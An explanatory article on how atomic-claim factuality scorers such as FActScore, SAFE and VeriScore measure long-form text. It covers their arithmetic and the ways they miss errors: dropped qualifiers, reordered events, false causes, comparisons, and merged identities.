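# What atomic-claim factuality scorers miss in long-form text

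## How an atomic-claim scorer turns a text into a number

Long text written by large language models often mixes true statements with false ones. An atomic-claim factuality scorer is a program that measures how much of such a text is true. It splits the text into short claims, looks up evidence for each one, decides whether the evidence supports it, and reports the share of claims that are supported. FActScore, published in 2023 and tested on biographies, established this method. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), by Jerry Wei and colleagues, and VeriScore applied it to other subjects in 2024. The scorer can miss a factual error at any step, and the final score doesn't show which step missed it.

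### Why claims and not sentences

Earlier evaluations gave one verdict to a whole text or to each sentence. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) showed how coarse these verdicts are. Annotators checked biographies by ChatGPT and two other systems against Wikipedia. ChatGPT's sentences held 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. A judge who fails every sentence with an unsupported claim would give zero to both biographies in the paper's opening illustration, though two thirds of the claims are supported in one and only a tenth in the other. A judge could instead use a label for partial support, but Min and colleagues objected that people may not agree on what "partial" means.

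They chose a smaller unit, the "atomic fact", a short sentence that carries one piece of information. Later papers mostly call it an atomic claim. One sentence in their data says that Ylona Garcia appeared in TV shows such as *ASAP*, *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera* and *Maalaala Mo Kaya*. It was split into eight claims. Wikipedia supported four: that she had appeared in various TV shows, that she had appeared in *ASAP*, what the letters of *ASAP* stand for, and that *ASAP* is a TV show. It did not support the two claims that she had appeared in the other programmes. The last two claims say that those programmes are TV shows, and the annotators marked them irrelevant because they depend on the unsupported claims. The paper's totals are consistent with including irrelevant claims in the denominator, so this sentence would score four out of eight, whereas a sentence-level judge would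 have marked the whole sentence as a failure.

### From text to verdicts

FActScore's automatic version splits the text into sentences and gives each one to a language model, InstructGPT, with worked examples of how to break a sentence into claims. The model isn't given the neighbouring sentences, so pronouns can remain in the claims. For example, one claim from a biography of Lanny Flaherty is "His notable film credits include The Game." How much to include in a single claim is also a matter of judgment. When human annotators revised InstructGPT's lists, they split claims further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%.

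FActScore compares every claim with the Wikipedia page of one known person, so an unresolved pronoun such as "his" does no harm. SAFE searches Google, where the same pronoun would make a poor query, so it needs decontextualization, the rewriting of a claim so that a reader can understand it alone. According to *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), SAFE reuses FActScore's extraction prompt with little more than a short task description added. It then prompts a model once per claim to replace vague references, and once more to decide whether the claim is relevant enough to check. Song and colleagues report a processing time of 35 minutes per 100 claims with GPT-4, without parallel calls.

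VeriScore does the splitting and the rewriting in one step. Its extractor reads a marked sentence together with up to three sentences before it and one after it, plus the question if the text answers one, and writes down claims from the marked sentence only. It also keeps only *verifiable* claims, which describe a single event or state with the modifiers needed to pin it down. Opinions, advice and fiction should yield no claim at all. (Annotators preferred the resulting lists to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons.)

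FActScore and VeriScore split text at different places. One of VeriScore's example claims, "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S.", keeps the year and place together. FActScore's prompt splits a sentence about an actor's debut into separate claims that he made his debut in a certain film, that the film is a film, and that it came out in 1992. In a comparison by Song and colleagues, FActScore's claims averaged 7 words and VeriScore-style claims averaged 12. The longer claims came from explanatory answers and the shorter ones from biographies, so the subject matter accounts for some of the gap.

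The scorer then retrieves evidence for each claim. FActScore uses a copy of the English Wikipedia from 1 April 2023, split into passages of up to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and retrieves five passages from the page of the person the text is about. VeriScore searches Google using the claim as the query and collects up to ten results. It reads each result's title, snippet and link, but not the linked page.

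To judge a claim, FActScore gives a language model the retrieved passages and the claim, asks "True or False?", and compares the probabilities of the two words. One variant adds a statistical test of how well the claim's wording fits the source text, and accepts a claim only if it passes both checks. VeriScore counts a claim as supported only if the evidence supports every part of it and contradicts none. Song and colleagues began with three labels for VeriScore: supported, contradicted and inconclusive. They merged the last two into "unsupported" because their annotators found only 9 contradicted claims among 320. FActScore's "Not-supported" label is just as broad. Both labels cover claims that the evidence refutes and claims that it doesn't address, so an unsupported claim may be true.

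VeriScore takes about 100 seconds to score an average response, according to *VERIFASTSCORE* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025). Such a response has 14 sentences and yields 23 claims, so VeriScore makes 14 calls to the extractor, 23 searches and 23 calls to the verifier. *VERIFASTSCORE* trains a single model to extract and judge all the claims in one pass, using VeriScore's output as training data.

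### The arithmetic

Let T be the number of claims that a scorer checks in a response, and S the number that it marks as supported. Factual precision is

P = S / T

FActScore is the average of P over all responses except those in which the model declined to answer. Min and colleagues report that the best variants of the automatic version give averages within two points of the human ones. They also point out that precision alone favours a model that writes little and refuses often, so they recommend publishing the refusal rate and the number of claims beside the score.

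SAFE built a penalty for brevity into the score, and VeriScore later adopted it, as *TriQua* (2026) recounts. The user of the scorer fixes a target number of supported claims, K, and computes

R = min(1, S / K)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which lies closer to the smaller of the two. Suppose a response contains 30 claims, 24 of them supported, and K is 40. Precision is 24/30 = 0.80, recall is 24/40 = 0.60, and F1@K is 0.96/1.40 = 0.69. A shorter response with 8 supported claims out of 10 also has a precision of 0.80, so FActScore would give both responses the same score. But the shorter response has a recall of only 8/40 = 0.20, which lowers its F1@K to 0.32.

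"Recall" is used loosely here, because nobody lists what the response should have said, and any K supported claims earn full recall, whether or not they are important. In VeriScore, K is the median number of claims extracted per response across all the models tested in a domain, which was 26 for biographies and 11 for everyday chatbot conversations. K therefore changes with the set of models. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) also scored biographies with VeriScore but set K at 20. A biography with 20 supported claims would get full recall in that study and 0.77 in the original one, so F1@K scores from different papers are not comparable unless K is the same.

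Two details in the published formulas can confuse readers. The VeriScore paper prints S with an extra division by the number of claims, although its text describes S as a count and later papers treat it as one. VeriFastScore includes all extracted claims, supported or not, in the recall term, which would give a recall of 30/40 = 0.75 and an F1@K of 0.77 in the example above.

### The method in 2026

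Newer evaluators have changed individual components more than the overall procedure. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) says that existing long-form evaluators generally decompose, search and verify, and it uses FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore as baselines for its own system. *ElementCheck* (2026) uses SAFE, VeriScore and VeriFastScore as baselines. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) applies the three original scorers and a newer one, FaStFact, to summaries. Amatya and colleagues used VeriScore as the common metric for long answers when they compared five ways of training models to be more factual, with 495 biography prompts and 253 general ones.

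Some researchers also use the scorers to produce training data. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran VeriScore on a model's individual reasoning steps, labelled each step by the share of its claims that passed, and trained models on those labels. They also used VeriScore as the main metric for the finished answers, so any scoring error affects both the trained models and the published results.

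### What FActScore takes for granted

Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind their definition:

- Whether the source supports a claim is not open to debate.
- Every claim in a response has equal weight.
- Pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap with each other.

They chose biographies and Wikipedia because the pair meets these conditions "to a reasonable degree". When two annotators labelled the same biographies, they agreed on 96% of labels for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI, a chatbot with a search engine. About 70% of the disagreements came from claims that were open to debate, such as whether Chadwick Boseman was a producer. He is not known as one, but he did produce a music video. Wikipedia also sometimes contradicts itself. For example, its pages give both 2008 and 2009 as the year Tim Fischer became Australia's ambassador to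 the Holy See. So the first and third assumptions hold fairly well for biographies. Equal weight is a convention from earlier work on summaries, and the annotation study does not test it. Under this convention, the claim that *ASAP* is a TV show counts as much as the claim that Garcia appeared in it.

The FActScore paper states the method's limits more plainly than most of its later users have. Its limitations section says that FActScore does not apply where facts are "more nuanced, open-ended, and debatable", or where the source often conflicts with itself. It adds that the method may not suit human-written text that is nuanced and contains intentional or implicit deception. The paper does not explain why, but one reason may be that the scorer checks statements one at a time, so it would pass a text that misleads through statements that are each true.

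### Three ways to miss an error

The FActScore annotators caught a wrong date in PerplexityAI's output, which said that Glover Teixeira became an American citizen on 25 November 2023. Wikipedia gives November 2020. An automatic scorer could miss this error in three ways.

The extractor could drop the false date while splitting the sentence, leaving only "Glover Teixeira became an American citizen", which is true and supported by the evidence. Or it could extract the full claim, but a filter such as SAFE's relevance check could remove it before any search. Or the full claim could reach the verifier with a passage about Teixeira's citizenship, and the verifier could miss the year and mark the claim as supported, which is a false acceptance.

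Precision rises by about the same amount whether false claims are lost in splitting, dropped by a filter, or accepted by the verifier. In the earlier example of a response with 30 claims, 24 true and 6 false, losing or dropping three of the false claims raises precision from 0.80 to 24/27 = 0.89, and accepting them raises it to 27/30 = 0.90. The errors need different fixes, because a better verifier can't catch a claim it never receives. They also differ in how easily an auditor can find them. The scorer's output shows a wrongly accepted claim next to its verdict, and a log can record a dropped claim, but a detail lost in splitting remains only in the original text. The distinction between lost and dropped claims is less clear in VeriScore, because its extractor filters as it writes and never lists the claims it rejects.

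The opposite fault is false rejection, in which the scorer marks a true claim as unsupported. This makes the text look less accurate than it is. Three false rejections in the same response, with no other mistakes, would lower precision to 21/30 = 0.70. Song and colleagues found an example in the claim "Google Angular supports dependency injection", about a tool for building websites. Annotators who saw only search snippets called it inconclusive because no snippet mentioned that Google maintains Angular, though a notice at the bottom of one of the pages confirms it.

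Few evaluations of scorers report these faults separately. Zheng and colleagues do so in part, using two measures on FaStFact-Bench, a test set with human annotations. The False Support Rate, the share of truly unsupported claims that a system marks as supported, was 47% for FActScore, 50% for VeriScore and 66% for SAFE. The researchers ran these baselines to compare with their own system, so the exact values deserve some caution, but they are high enough to make false acceptance a serious problem for all three. Claim-extraction F1, which measures how well a system's list of claims matches the reference list, was 31% for FActScore, 47% for VeriScore and 57% for SAFE. These scores are harder to interpret because Zheng and colleagues pair claims one to one by similarity of wording, so a scorer that cuts a sentence into smaller pieces than the annotators did loses points even when it has left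 nothing out.

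## Qualifiers and details lost when text is split into claims

A sentence can be false even when every claim taken from it is true. Take an invented example: "She is the only woman to have won the prize twice." Suppose that another woman has also won it twice. A decomposer might turn the sentence into three claims:

- She is a woman.
- She won the prize.
- She won the prize twice.

All three claims are true, so the false sentence scores 3 out of 3. The verifier judged each claim correctly, but splitting the sentence had already removed the word "only".

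"Only" is easy to lose because it makes a statement about other people. Written out in full, the sentence has two parts:

1. She is a woman who won the prize twice.
2. For every person y, if y is a woman who won the prize twice, then y is she.

The three claims cover part 1. Part 2 is about all the other winners, and a decomposer that lists facts about one person can easily leave it out.

Suppose instead that the decomposer keeps "She is the only woman to have won the prize twice" as a fourth claim, and the verifier rejects it. The sentence now scores 3 out of 4, because the scorer gives the false claim no more weight than "She is a woman". A scorer that left the sentence whole would give it 0 out of 1. The same error can therefore leave the score unchanged, lower it by a quarter or reduce it to zero, depending on how the decomposer splits the sentence.

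### What gets lost

Other small words and phrases can disappear in the same way. The examples in this table are also invented.

| What is lost | Sentence | Claim after the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusivity | She is the only woman to have won the prize twice. | She won the prize twice. |
| Quantity | All twelve jurors voted to convict. | Jurors voted to convict. |
| Condition | The drug is safe if the patient's kidneys are healthy. | The drug is safe. |
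| Hedge | The fire may have started in the kitchen. | The fire started in the kitchen. |
| Attribution | Critics say that the mayor took bribes. | The mayor took bribes. |
| Negation | The treaty did not end the war. | The treaty ended the war. |

A claim that drops "only" or "all twelve" still follows from the original sentence, but it can be true when the sentence is false. If a text says "All twelve jurors voted to convict" when only ten did, the claim "Jurors voted to convict" passes and the scorer misses the error. Dropping a year or a place has the same effect, as in the earlier example of Glover Teixeira's citizenship.

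A claim that loses its condition, hedge or attribution is usually stronger than the original sentence, so a true sentence can look false. For example, "Critics say the mayor took bribes" is accurate if critics do say so, even if nobody has shown that he did. If the sentence is reduced to "The mayor took bribes", the claim is unsupported, and the scorer counts it as an error by the model that wrote the text.

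A lost attribution can also hide an error. Suppose a text says that the coroner called a death an accident, but only a later inquiry reached that conclusion. If the extracted claim is only "The death was an accident", it passes, and the false statement about the coroner goes unchecked. Losing a "not" reverses the claim, so a true sentence yields a false claim and vice versa.

(VeriScore's deliberate omission of opinions and advice is a separate matter.)

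### Six ways to split the same biographies

In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) tested how much the score depends on the decomposer. They took the biographies that Min and colleagues had released, which cover 500 people and were written by each of 12 language models. They split these same texts into claims in six ways and scored every set of claims with the same verifier.

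Three of the decomposers used existing prompts from FActScore, the WiCE dataset, and Chen and colleagues. The fourth gave the language model a grammatical analysis of each sentence along with the prompt. The fifth used PredPatt, a program that uses grammar to pick out each predicate and the things it applies to. A language model then turned these fragments into sentences. The sixth used the researchers' own prompt, based on Bertrand Russell's idea that complex facts consist of atomic ones. In its worked examples, each claim gives one property of a thing or one relation between two things.

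| Decomposer | Claims per biography | Claims that follow from the sentence | Mean FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore prompt | 32.6 | 97.2% | 35.3% |
| Chen and colleagues' prompt | 32.9 | 97.2% | 34.9% |
| Prompt with grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 93.9% | 33.8% |
| WiCE prompt | 20.2 | 98.1% | 33.0% |
| Russell-inspired prompt | 43.5 | 96.0% | 33.0% |
| PredPatt | 33.2 | 86.0% | 24.1% |

Bad claims, such as "The bachelor possessed a master's degree", account for much of PredPatt's low score. The other five decomposers' averages lie within 2.3 points of each other, but the spread is wider for some models. GPT-4's biographies scored between 51.1% and 56.1% under those five, a wider range than GPT-4's 3.7-point lead over ChatGPT with FActScore's own prompt. Someone comparing two models scored with different prompts could therefore mistake a difference in splitting for a difference in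 accuracy.

The number of claims doesn't predict the score. The Russell-inspired prompt produced more than twice as many claims as the WiCE prompt and reached the same average. (The scores include a penalty for short outputs, which may have cost the WiCE prompt some points.)

Wanner and colleagues also report that every method missed claims, but the evidence is thin. They compared the methods' lists with their own manual lists for two sentences by GPT-4, one about Alfred Hitchcock and one about John Nash. A "missed" claim also doesn't always mean lost information. No method produced "Alfred Hitchcock passed away", because every method attached the date or place of his death, but verifying the longer claim also verifies that he died. The comparison therefore shows that the methods split text less finely than the researchers did, but it doesn't measure how often qualifiers are lost.

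Splitting a sentence less finely can preserve a qualifier. For the sentence about Nash, FActScore's prompt produced a series of claims, each repeating the last with a little more detail. Wanner and colleagues count this as a weakness because an error in the repeated part can make several claims fail. But the longest claim may be the only one that still contains "only" or "if". The scorer then catches an error involving that word, though the shorter claims still pass and reduce its effect on the score, as in the 3-out-of-4 version of the prize example.

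Very small claims can all be true even when the sentence they came from is false. Suppose a text says that a woman earned a master's degree in Paris in 1948, but she actually earned a bachelor's degree there that year and her master's in Rome in 1950. A decomposer that allows one relation per claim could write "She earned a master's degree", "She earned a degree in Paris" and "She earned a degree in 1948". All three are true. Together they include every detail in the sentence, but they no longer link the master's degree to Paris or 1948.

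### The same extractor run twice

Even the same decomposer can extract different claims from the same text on each run. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, it returned identical claim lists for fewer than half of them. A single changed word makes two lists different, so the result doesn't show how many of the changes altered a claim's meaning. But a qualifier kept in one run may be missing from the next.

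The same researchers evaluated one model twice on 64 prompts with SAFE, and its F1@100 differed by 1.51 points between the two evaluations, with a confidence interval from −2.05 to +5.04. Their first estimate of the gain from a training method called FactAlign was 2.72 points, well inside that interval. Changes in search results or verdicts, as well as extraction noise, could explain some of the difference between the evaluations.

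They then scored the trained and untrained models together on the same 190 prompts and found a gain of 2.68 points, with a narrower interval of 1.28 to 4.15. Comparing models prompt by prompt removes the variation due to prompt difficulty but, as Amatya and colleagues point out, not the noise from extraction. Repeated runs can reveal a claim that appears in one list and not in another, but not a word that the extractor drops every time.

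### Does splitting preserve truth?

A scorer that judges a sentence by its claims needs two things to hold. Call the sentence s and its claims c₁ to cₙ:

- Each claim follows from s. Otherwise a true sentence could yield a false claim.
- The claims c₁ to cₙ, taken together, imply s. Otherwise a false sentence could yield only true claims.

If both conditions hold, the sentence is true exactly when all its claims are true. The three-claim version of the prize example meets the first but fails the second. The claim "The mayor took bribes" fails the first because it doesn't follow from "Critics say that the mayor took bribes".

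Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 works on formal methods for fact-checking and related problems, and found no accepted criterion for when splitting a claim in ordinary language into atoms preserves its truth. By formal methods they mean mainly techniques whose output, such as a proof, another program can check. They list the lack of a criterion among the field's open problems.

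The survey acknowledges limits to that finding. The researchers searched by following citations from a starting set and stopped at 31 August 2026. They claim only that no such criterion appears in the work they collected. Splitting may still work in most cases, but a scorer's users have to rely on tests of particular decomposers because there is no general guarantee.

Part of the problem has a solution in a narrower setting, knowledge graphs, which are databases of entities and the relations between them. In their survey, Kekatos and colleagues describe work that pairs 43,821 claims with logical formulas, which a program can then evaluate. The formulas can express comparisons and counts, for example that exactly one woman has won a prize twice. But the program checks the formula, not the English claim, so if the translation dropped the word "only", the program will correctly prove the wrong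 statement. They also note that these formulas don't yet cover other limits on ordinary claims, such as the period or population a claim is about.

As a first step, Kekatos and colleagues suggest stating the property in natural logic and testing existing decomposers against it. Natural logic works directly on the words of a sentence and tracks which changes make it weaker or stronger. This seems well suited to lost qualifiers, since dropping "all twelve" weakens a claim while dropping "critics say" strengthens it.

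### Filters and coverage checks

The simplest repair is a filter that discards claims not supported by the sentence they came from, as Wanner and colleagues recommend. With a good judge, this would remove "The drug is safe" when the sentence says the drug is safe only under some condition. But the filter can't restore the condition, so the scorer would check nothing about the drug's safety. It also can't detect a missing "only", because "She won the prize twice" follows from the original sentence.

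In their experiment, the filter removed few claims but raised the scores. With FActScore's prompt, the mean score rose from 35.3% to 38.0%. ChatGPT's score rose from 52.2% to 59.9%, although the filter removed an average of only 0.6 of its 33 claims per biography. Refusals probably explain much of that increase, because the decomposers had also split replies such as "I'm sorry, I don't have any information" into claims. The higher score is weak evidence that the filter improved the set of claims drawn from ordinary sentences.

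A coverage check looks for information in the sentence that the claims leave out. Wanner and colleagues' DecompScore partly measures this. It is the average number of claims per text that follow from their original sentences, so each valid claim a decomposer adds raises its score. The Russell-inspired prompt scored highest at 42.3, compared with 31.7 for FActScore's prompt and 20.0 for WiCE's.

But a count can't show which detail is missing. For the prize sentence, a decomposer could replace the claim containing "only" with "She won a prize" and keep the same DecompScore. Wanner and colleagues had no reference lists, so they could not say what the best score for a text would be. They advise reading the claims as well as counting them. The evaluator VeriFact looks for missing facts more directly and also tries to recover lost links between claims.

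### Training a decomposer

Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, trained a small model to split sentences into claims in a way that helps the verifier. In one call per sentence, the model finds the checkable part and rewrites it to make sense on its own. It then lists the relationships that the claims must preserve, including attribution, negation, comparison and cause, before writing the claims.

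The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 13,700 examples written by a 405-billion-parameter model. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers and learns to favour those with higher rewards. The reward gave equal weight to correct formatting, the quality of each claim, and the verifier's accuracy. Another language model judged the quality of each claim using a checklist, which included whether the claim had all its necessary qualifiers.

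The checklist covers only the claims that the decomposer wrote, so a fact left out altogether has no entry to fail. The verifier part of the reward can catch some of these omissions. It equals

r = 1 − (p − l)²

where p is the geometric mean of the verifier's probabilities that the claims are supported. The label l is 1 if the original sentence is supported and 0 if it isn't.

In this formula, l = 0 for the false prize sentence. If the verifier gives each of the three true claims a probability of 0.95, p is 0.95 and the reward is only 0.10. If a fourth claim keeps the word "only" and gets a probability of 0.05, p falls to 0.46 and the reward rises to 0.79. Keeping the whole sentence as one claim with a probability of 0.05 would give a reward of almost 1.00. The reward is therefore higher when the qualifier is kept, but higher still when the sentence isn't split at all. If the sentence had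 been true, dropping "only" would not have lowered the reward.

When Magomere and colleagues trained a model on the formatting and verifier rewards alone, without the examples or the checklist, it produced 1.49 claims per sentence on biographies written by PerplexityAI, down from 2.00 before training. Its F1 rose from 67.5% to 72.7% on those biographies but fell from 68.6% to 64.9% on FELM, a set of ChatGPT answers on wider subjects. With the full training method, F1 on FELM fell only to 67.2%.

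Across six test settings, the verifier averaged 71.4% balanced accuracy with claims from the fully trained decomposer. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of supported texts accepted and the share of unsupported texts rejected. The verifier averaged 68.5% when the same decomposer had the same instructions but no training, 69.6% with VeriScore's prompt, and 64.3% with FActScore's. The trained decomposer produced 8.1 claims per input, about as many as VeriScore's prompt, compared with 22.9 from FActScore's, so it also needs fewer searches than FActScore.

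The gain is uneven. On the two sets where the system had to judge whole responses, balanced accuracy was only about 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. The decomposer also depends on the verifier it was trained with. When the researchers switched to another verifier, balanced accuracy on longer passages by ChatGPT fell from 81.6% to 65.9%.

Better verification also doesn't prove that the decomposer loses fewer qualifiers. Three of the researchers rated claims from 429 sentences without knowing which method had produced them. The trained decomposer's claims were only as complete as those from the baselines, including FActScore's prompt. FActScore's claims were complete but scored near zero for uniqueness, which fits the earlier point that its repetition can preserve details. So the training seems to have made the claims cleaner and more useful, with no clear gain in coverage.

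### Larger claims and more context

Another way to keep qualifiers is to split the text less. Magomere and colleagues mention work on "molecular facts", claims that are as small as possible but include whatever a reader needs to understand them on their own. VeriScore similarly uses longer claims that keep a year or place with the event.

Splitting too little has a cost, which shows in their tests of an earlier trained system called DyDecomp. It learns when to split and produced only 1.7 claims per input on average. On long answers by Microsoft Copilot, it led the verifier to accept 94% of the supported responses but to reject only 8% of the unsupported ones. The finer decomposer accepted 61% and rejected 50%. Magomere and colleagues think that a search for a large claim is less likely to turn up the evidence against one false part of it. (DyDecomp still has the highest printed F1 on this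 set, 67.6%. An equal average over the two labels could not reach 58% with so few rejections, so balanced accuracy is the safer measure.)

The extractor can also read more text at a time without writing larger claims. Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FaStfact*, argue that an extractor working sentence by sentence cannot extract claims whose parts lie in different sentences, and that it produces repeated and unclear claims. They found 39 faulty cases among the 57 claims that SAFE extracted from one 19-sentence response. Their evaluator, FaStfact, extracts claims from blocks of several sentences, and the user can set the block length.

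FaStfact used an average of 5,615 tokens per response, compared with 22,848 for VeriScore and 49,622 for SAFE. Its average F1 was 0.78, close to the 0.79 calculated from human annotations, while VeriScore gave 0.90 and SAFE 0.96. These differences can't be attributed to longer blocks alone, because FaStfact also lets the extractor judge easy claims from its own knowledge, which saves searches, and reads whole web pages instead of snippets.

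Human corrections to FaStfact's claim lists show more directly what it missed. On average, annotators left 14.8 claims per response unchanged, revised 0.9, removed 1.2 and added 2.2, so about one in eight of the roughly 17.9 claims in the corrected lists had been missing. Because annotators started from FaStfact's own output, the corrected lists probably favour it over the other scorers and may still lack details the annotators overlooked. The counts also don't distinguish a missing qualifier, such as "only", from a missing sentence.

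## Errors in how claims relate to one another

A scorer can also miss an error when every claim is complete and every verdict is right. Suppose a local history contains this passage: "The factory's safety inspector resigned. Fire destroyed the main workshop. The owners paid compensation to the workers." All three events happened, but the fire came first and the inspector resigned because of it. A reader would think the workshop burned down while the factory had no inspector. The scorer finds evidence for all three claims and gives the passage 3 out of 3.

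Factual precision depends only on how many of the claims are supported, not on their order. The true history and the false one contain the same claims, so they must get the same score, however good the verifier is. Only an extra claim about the link, such as "The fire happened after the inspector resigned", could separate them. A decomposer might write that claim if the passage contained a word like "then", but here the order of the sentences is the only clue.

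### Wrong order of events

In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) built a test called MontageLie out of false stories that rearrange the events of true ones. In their opening example, Mike is violent towards Amy, the couple break up, and Amy later goes out with John. The false version puts the outing first, so the outing seems to have provoked the violence.

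The researchers sampled 1,303 texts with their summaries from two existing collections. SummScreen has transcripts of television series with recaps written by people, and BookSum has literary texts with long summaries. The source texts averaged about 4,200 words and the summaries about 260. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, split each summary into a list of events in chronological order. A program then shuffled the list by a controlled amount:

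ShuffleD = (pairs of events in reversed order) / (all pairs of events)

A story with ten events has 45 pairs of events. The easiest lies reverse 80–90% of these pairs (36 to 40), and the hardest reverse 5–15% (3 to 6). Two more difficulty levels fall in between.

GPT-4o-mini wrote each false story one event at a time and was told that each new event happened after everything already written. When it received the whole list of events at once, it often failed to keep the order. It also retold the true summaries and the false stories in other narrative styles, for example with flashbacks. A flashback changes the order in which events are told but not the order in which they happened, so a good scorer should still accept a true story told that way.

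Two annotators checked 200 of the lies. At every level of difficulty, at least 96% differed in meaning from the original summary and at least 98% kept its events intact. But a language model wrote all of the lies, and Zheng, Lapata and Pan caution that the lies may not resemble misinformation written by people.

The researchers compared scorers by AUC-ROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen true text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect scorer gets 100%. They tested 17 evaluators, including these:

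| Evaluator | What it compares with the source | Easiest lies | Hardest lies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Atomic claims | 50.9% | 49.7% | 50.5% |
| AlignScore | Sentences | 56.5% | 56.3% | 56.6% |
| ROUGE-1 | Single words | 53.9% | 54.1% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Whole text | 65.8% | 59.2% | 63.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole text | 68.8% | 58.6% | 64.2% |

No existing evaluator averaged higher than GPT-4o-mini reading the whole text. FActScore did no better than guessing at any level, although it used the same model to judge claims. It gave high scores to both true and false stories, as expected from the formula for precision.

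The sentence-level result needs care because ROUGE-1 counts the words two texts share and ignores their order, so its 54% must come from small differences in wording between the true and false texts. AlignScore's 56.6% may have the same cause. The whole-text judges did seem to detect the order, because they did better when more of it was wrong. Much stronger models released since then may do better when they read the whole text, but using one as FActScore's verifier should make little difference because the individual claims would still be true.

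### A scorer that checks the order

Zheng, Lapata and Pan also propose a scorer of their own, DoveScore. It separates events, such as a resignation, from descriptive facts that have no place in a sequence, such as the number of hearts an octopus has. After checking each claim, it sorts the supported events twice, once in the order the source gives and once in the order the text gives. The order score, S_EO, is 1 minus the ShuffleD between the two lists. The final score is

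DoveScore = α × S_E × S_EO + (1 − α) × S_D

where S_E and S_D are the supported shares of events and descriptive facts, and α is the share of all claims that are events. Suppose that a text has eight events and two descriptive facts, all supported, but 7 of the 28 pairs of events are in the wrong order. Then S_EO is 0.75 and DoveScore is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 = 0.80. FActScore would be 1.00.

DoveScore averaged 65.3% on MontageLie, 14.8 points better than FActScore with the same underlying model, but only one point better than asking that model to judge the whole text. On the hardest lies it reached 57.9%, slightly below both whole-text judges in the table.

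The formula may explain some of the weakness on hard cases. In a story with ten events, four reversed pairs lower the order score by only 9%, even if one of them swaps a crime with its motive. A few sorting mistakes would lower a true story's score just as much. The researchers say the sorting step most needs work.

### False causes

The factory passage implied a false cause through the order of its sentences, but a text can also state one outright. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, give a deliberately absurd example: Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are correct, so the sentence gets a perfect score if the decomposer extracts them separately.

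Song and colleagues give the example of a claim that Chuck Norris won the 1968 World Full-Contact Karate Championships, and that this victory "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A scorer could confirm the victory from a list of champions and the reputation from a magazine profile, but neither source would show that the victory strengthened the reputation. Verifying that requires evidence of how people regarded Norris before and after the championships. The two smaller claims would still be true if his reputation was already secure, or if it came mostly from later fights.

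VeriScore can keep the sentence whole, but Song and colleagues expect verifiers to mark such long claims as inconclusive, which VeriScore counts as unsupported. Search snippets often confirm the parts of a claim without mentioning the connection between them. Keeping the sentence whole can therefore lead VeriScore to reject a true causal link, although splitting it could let a false one pass. Song and colleagues also admit that their definition of a verifiable claim, which allows one event or state per claim, doesn't make clear whether this sentence has one claim or three.

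Some causal statements can't be sensibly split into atomic claims. Song and colleagues give the example that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. Splitting this statement removes "set a precedent" and leaves only the fact that he was impeached and a general opinion about impeachment.

Even a scorer that extracts the causal link needs a way to test it. *Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) gives rules for comparing a claimed cause with causes described in the evidence. Suppose the claim is that A causes B, and the evidence is that C causes D, where B and D are the same event. If A causes C, the evidence supports the claim, because A causes D through C. If A causes C but the evidence is that C prevents D, then under the rules, A prevents D, which contradicts the claim.

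These rules can explain a verdict better than a bare "supported" label. But when one event causes a second and the second causes a third, the first doesn't always count as a cause of the third. A fall may put a man in hospital, and the hospital may save his life, yet few people would say that the fall saved him. A verifier that follows the chain mechanically could accept the claim that it did.

### False comparisons

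The invented sentence "Unlike her brother, Ana studied medicine" is false if her brother studied medicine too. A decomposer could reduce it to "Ana has a brother" and "Ana studied medicine", which are both true but omit the contrast.

Magomere and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring their decomposer to list and preserve relationships between claims, including contrasts, concessions and similarities. But the decomposer works on one sentence at a time, so it could still lose a contrast between Ana in one sentence and her brother in the next.

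Sometimes a claim keeps the comparison but leaves out one of the things compared. *VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "missing comparandum". One of its examples is a claim that the Intel i7 4770k is an older processor, with no mention of what it is older than. Another says that sustainable aviation fuels cut emissions by 80%, but omits "compared to jet fuels".

If an extracted claim omits what something is being compared with, the verifier can miss an error because it may find support for a different comparison. Suppose a text wrongly says that a fuel cuts emissions by 80% compared with hydrogen. If the extracted claim is only that the fuel cuts emissions by 80%, a page comparing it with ordinary jet fuel could seem to confirm the claim.

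### Two people merged into one

Chiang and Lee mainly study a different error, in which a model combines facts about people with the same name. They asked Meta's Llama-2-13b-chat for a biography of Dick Hanley. It gave him the birth year of the swimmer Dick Hanley, 1936, and the death year of the Dick Hanley known for American football, 1970. Every claim in the biography is supported by one of the two men's Wikipedia pages, so its FActScore is 100%, although it describes a man who never existed.

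The original FActScore study compared each biography with one known person's page, which would have exposed the mixture. Chiang and Lee allow support from any Wikipedia page, and a scorer that searches the web has the same weakness. Decontextualization may not help, because replacing "he" with "Dick Hanley" still leaves two possible men. The verifier would reject the claim only if it said "Dick Hanley, the swimmer, died in 1970."

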